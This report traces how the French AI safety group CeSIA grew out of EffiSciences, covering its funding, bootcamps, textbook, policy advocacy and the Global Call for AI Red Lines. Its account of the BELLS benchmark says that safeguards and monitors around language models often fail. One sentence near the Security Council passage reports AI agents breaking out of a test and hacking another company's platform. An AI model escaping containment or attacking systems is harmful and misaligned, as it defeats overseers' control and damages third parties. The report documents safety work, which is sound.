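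ML4Good's main funder, Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists £709,496 for the bootcamps over two years, about six times the January 2025 grant. The notice describes what the money is for but does not assess earlier camps. The funder may have seen results that ML4Good has not published, so the grant is some evidence in the programme's favour, but it does not give other organisers a success rate they could use in planning.

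## What became of the planned projects, and how the unit became CeSIA

The 2023 post ended with five plans for the following year: research openings for students, bootcamps abroad, closer ties with French academia, more work on AI governance, and media appearances. The last two grew the most and became the main work of CeSIA, which took over from the unit in 2024.

### The roadmap and its results

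The unit put research openings first because it was training more would-be researchers than programmes such as MATS could take. An internship at EffiSciences would give students some experience to show when they applied to laboratories and PhD programmes. Dana and colleagues also saw a chance to start an AI safety laboratory at a top university in Paris and were looking into it. They wanted public institutions to create research positions and funders to pay for projects.

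The internships remained part of the plan, and CeSIA's first budget set aside $50,000 for research grants and internships. It is unclear how many students received internships or what became of the laboratory. In late 2024, CeSIA's description of its work listed research by its own team but no university laboratory. Public money for the subject did come eventually. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria, the national computer science institute, launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. The unit had hoped for this sort of funding, though its efforts may have played no part in securing it.

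The bootcamps abroad were meant to find the best students in other countries and start them on careers in AI safety. Dana and colleagues had in mind Italy and India, which had people close to the field but nobody set up to look for the most promising newcomers. The plan grew well beyond its original scope. ML4Good became a separate organisation and held camps as far away as Brazil and Singapore.

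Dana and colleagues hoped that closer ties with academia would give AI safety the standing that AI ethics already had and draw established researchers to the field. They largely succeeded in teaching. The Turing Seminar continued, the course material grew into a textbook, and by late 2024 CeSIA was helping ENS Paris-Saclay with an online course. It is harder to say whether any established researchers changed their agendas. By 2024, CeSIA was also worried about relations with AI ethics. In its funding request that year, it described the two fields as somewhat divided and saw the first signs of that split in France. It responded by inviting experts from both fields to the same panels and round tables.

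The governance plan was partly at odds with the team's intention to leave concrete measures to other organisations. The 2023 post justified the plan on the grounds that technically trained people might be good at some kinds of policy research, such as studying computing power, forecasting AI progress or designing safety benchmarks. Within about a year, the team was writing policy briefs and looking for a head of policy, so the original division of labour did not last long.

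By mid-2023, public debate about AI risk had opened up, and French newspapers regularly ran articles on AI. EffiSciences had appeared in several outlets, but never to talk about AI risk specifically. CeSIA later put far more effort into media work than the roadmap had suggested.

### How CeSIA began

CeSIA's announcement of late 2024 dates its founding to March of that year, but its funding request on Manifund gives May. The team may have decided in March and launched in May, but neither text explains the difference. EffiSciences was CeSIA's legal structure until CeSIA could register as a separate non-profit, so Florent Berthet told a would-be donor to give to EffiSciences and offered to pass on the full amount. EffiSciences' accounts for 2024 should therefore include CeSIA's money.

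After the split, EffiSciences kept its other two subjects, biological risks and climate change. It still runs training in biosecurity, which is protection against dangerous pathogens.

The founding team came mostly from the old unit. Ségerie became executive director and Berthet head of operations. Manuel Bimich, who had been involved in the AI work since its early days, took charge of strategy. Alexandre Variengien, an independent researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, was head of research. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director.

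They asked for a budget of $338,000 for the first twelve months:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $212,000 | 63% |
| Research grants and internships | $50,000 | 15% |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 | 7% |
| Offices, equipment, travel and other general costs | $52,000 | 15% |

The salaries covered the equivalent of six full-time posts, at about $35,000 each. That is not much for Paris, especially for a group that needed people who understood AI and knew how to deal with French ministries. CeSIA listed difficulty finding such people among the most likely causes of failure. When it published the request, it had already raised $150,000 and still needed another $188,000.

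By the end of the year the funders included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation. Ryan Kidd paid for most of the work on the textbook through Manifund. Some grants were for general operations and others for particular projects.

### Too many missions for a small organisation?

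Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the funding request that advocacy, research and field-building seemed "very different things for such a small and new org". He asked why CeSIA had chosen to do all three and whether it was worried about spreading itself too thin.

Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work later, but thought it was worth trying several approaches first to see which had the most effect. The activities also supported one another. Courses and bootcamps brought in volunteers, and technical projects gave CeSIA something to offer the public institutions it wanted to advise. Berthet added that the team knew from two years' experience how much time field-building took, that the research needed only a few people, and that more than 15 volunteers were helping.

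The reply was weakest on advocacy, which was supposed to become a core activity. Public awareness work had about half a paid position and three or four volunteers, and policy advocacy had not properly begun. Relying on volunteers for a new mission is also risky, as the unit had learned from its self-study groups.

Trying everything first is a reasonable plan if the organisation later drops something, and CeSIA handed ML4Good to a separate body within the year. By early 2026, according to Segerie, its seven staff worked on French policy, the EU AI Act, and international agreements. CeSIA also changed how it described itself, from an organisation for training, research and information in its newsletter issue *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* to an independent think tank in its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, published after the February 2026 international AI summit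 in New Delhi.

So Nanda was right to doubt that the three missions would last side by side. The early breadth was still useful, because a group with no course, textbook or technical work would have found it harder to get regulators to listen.

### What CeSIA did in its first year

By late 2024 CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers. It held a series of round tables called the Turing Dialogues, whose participants included the OECD, the French AI company Mistral, the data protection authority and the national cybersecurity agency. It also helped organise a symposium in Paris where Stuart Russell and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio gave talks.

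CeSIA's main technical project was BELLS, a benchmark that tests the filters and monitoring systems around a language model instead of the model itself. CeSIA found that existing safeguards often failed in situations their makers had not anticipated. The OECD added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

CeSIA openly valued research partly for the "new narratives" it could present when discussing AI risks. Here, the message was that evaluations and safeguards were not ready. Choosing a research topic because it matters to policy is legitimate, but readers have reason to want other groups to repeat the tests, since a finding that safeguards worked well would have been less useful to CeSIA.

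The textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, grew out of the Turing Seminar. Dana and colleagues had promised it in 2023 so that other university groups could run similar courses. CeSIA wrote in December 2025 that thousands of students used it, while Segerie more cautiously put the number at "1,000+" a few months later. Both figures are far larger than the 40 students who took the seminar in its first year, although students counted as using the textbook may have read only one chapter.

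To reach the general public, CeSIA advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month, which CeSIA equated to almost 10% of French YouTube users. The true share was probably lower, because some people will have watched twice and many French speakers live in other countries. The audience was still much larger than the 250 students who had heard the unit's talks.

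### How much influence it had

Most of the evidence for CeSIA's influence on policy comes from CeSIA. Some of its claims are easier to check than others.

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Segerie writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that the final draft included its recommendations word for word. A reader could check this claim by comparing CeSIA's submissions with the Code, but Segerie does not identify the passages. Many organisations took part, and several may have asked for the same thing.

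CeSIA also counted 11 citations of its work in the final report on the expert consultation for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The citations are easy to verify and suggest that CeSIA's contribution was useful in writing the report, but they show little about its effect on the summit.

The outcome for the French evaluation institute is harder to judge. In 2024 CeSIA was advising the government on a national body to test AI systems. It expected the national metrology laboratory, with which it had close links, to set up this body. On 31 January 2025 France announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, led by the government's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security. CeSIA got the kind of institute it wanted, though with a different body in charge. Other countries had already created similar institutes, so France might well have created one without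 CeSIA's advice.

From 2026 to 2028, Segerie is an official evaluator for the EU AI Office on risks of harmful manipulation, in a consortium with Apart Research and two other organisations. This is the strongest sign of official trust because it gives CeSIA a defined job in applying the rules, rather than just an invitation to comment on them.

Segerie also credits CeSIA and ML4Good with moving "hundreds of professionals" into AI safety careers. In 2024, CeSIA put the number at just over 30. It could have grown that much, since ML4Good was running many more camps, but the CV gives no exact count and doesn't explain how people were counted.

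### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's best-known project, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, grew out of a newspaper op-ed it published in 2024. The op-ed, which Bengio supported, argued that governments urgently needed to define limits that AI must not cross. In September 2025, CeSIA turned the idea into an international campaign with The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented the call at the UN General Assembly.

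The campaign uses "red line" to mean a ban on any use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances, such as letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The organisers do not endorse a particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. In the French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, they urge governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

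Leaving the list open made it easier to gather signatures from people who disagree about which dangers matter most. It also postponed the hardest part, agreeing on specific red lines, since governments that support the idea in general can still reject every line proposed.

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and by mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and several Chinese research institutes. CeSIA's summaries of the list slightly overstate the signatories' credentials. Of its "12 Nobel laureates", nine won a prize themselves and three are connected to an organisation that won the Peace Prize. CeSIA's job advertisement *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* also mentions 11 former heads of state. The campaign's own site lists 11 "former heads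 of state and ministers", and the signatories it features include three former presidents and one former prime minister.

CeSIA next planned to turn the signatures into policy. In a December 2025 funding request, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, it asked for $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and estimated that a full year would cost about $400,000. The plan had a technical part and a diplomatic part.

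The technical part was to get AI companies to agree on common thresholds for dangerous capabilities. CeSIA pointed out that OpenAI's threshold for AI speeding up AI research was a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's was a doubling. It argued that without a shared standard, the more cautious company is at a disadvantage. In March 2026 it helped organise a workshop in London where representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies compared their thresholds.

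The diplomatic part was to find a government to champion the cause. France looked promising because it held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. CeSIA hoped for a G7 statement in June on preparing for a coordinated slowdown of AI development in an emergency, and for a General Assembly resolution in September on red lines.

France put the subject before the Security Council on 23 September 2026, when its foreign minister chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This is close to what CeSIA had wanted from France, but governments had good reason to discuss the subject without any campaign, because in July AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked another company's platform.

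A binding agreement was still far away. That same week, the American representative warned the Council against letting international dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance". President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

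Support for the idea grew within the UN. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had asked for agreed limits that September. But in late November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they finish on time, the framework will come almost a year after the deadline in the Global Call.

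CeSIA had planned for partial success by defining a scale of seven levels. The second level was greater awareness among senior policymakers, and the seventh was a UN resolution opening negotiations by the end of 2026. The events of that autumn fit the second level and perhaps the third, which was getting common risk thresholds onto the agenda of major international forums. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this is due to CeSIA.

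### CeSIA in 2026

CeSIA commissioned the polling company OpinionWay to ask French people about AI. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reported that 8% wanted faster AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause. When asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation.

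The headline figure of 8% is good evidence that few French people are eager for a faster AI race. The poll is weaker evidence of public demand for CeSIA's policies. Half of the respondents wanted neither to speed AI up nor to slow it sharply, and the second question made people choose between two things that many of them probably want together. A group that campaigns on the issue had also commissioned the poll.

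CeSIA's European work turned to enforcement of the AI Act. On 9 July 2026 it wrote to the president of the European Commission jointly with six other European organisations, Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act. They asked for the Act to be applied diligently once the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. These powers include ordering evaluations and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. In its newsletter that month, *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA complained that developers still assessed their own models against thresholds they had set themselves.

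The same newsletter describes two projects that followed from the red lines campaign. CeSIA helped draft the section on prohibited practices in a model treaty published by the Future of Life Institute. It also analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, and found that 73% mentioned safety and that more favoured binding rules than voluntary ones. People who write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to want it, so the result reflects the debate there rather than world opinion.

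In the spring of 2026 CeSIA was hiring three people, including a head of policy analysis and someone to run communications. Its aim for the next 18 months was to build what is needed to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. It had seven staff before these hires, one fewer than in late 2024, but no longer had to run the bootcamps.

CeSIA's budget may have grown much more than its team. In December 2025, Longview Philanthropy recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, or $1 million a year, roughly three times its first annual budget. When CeSIA disclosed the recommendation later that month, it had not yet received any of the money, and its separate appeal for the red lines campaign had raised nothing with nine days left.
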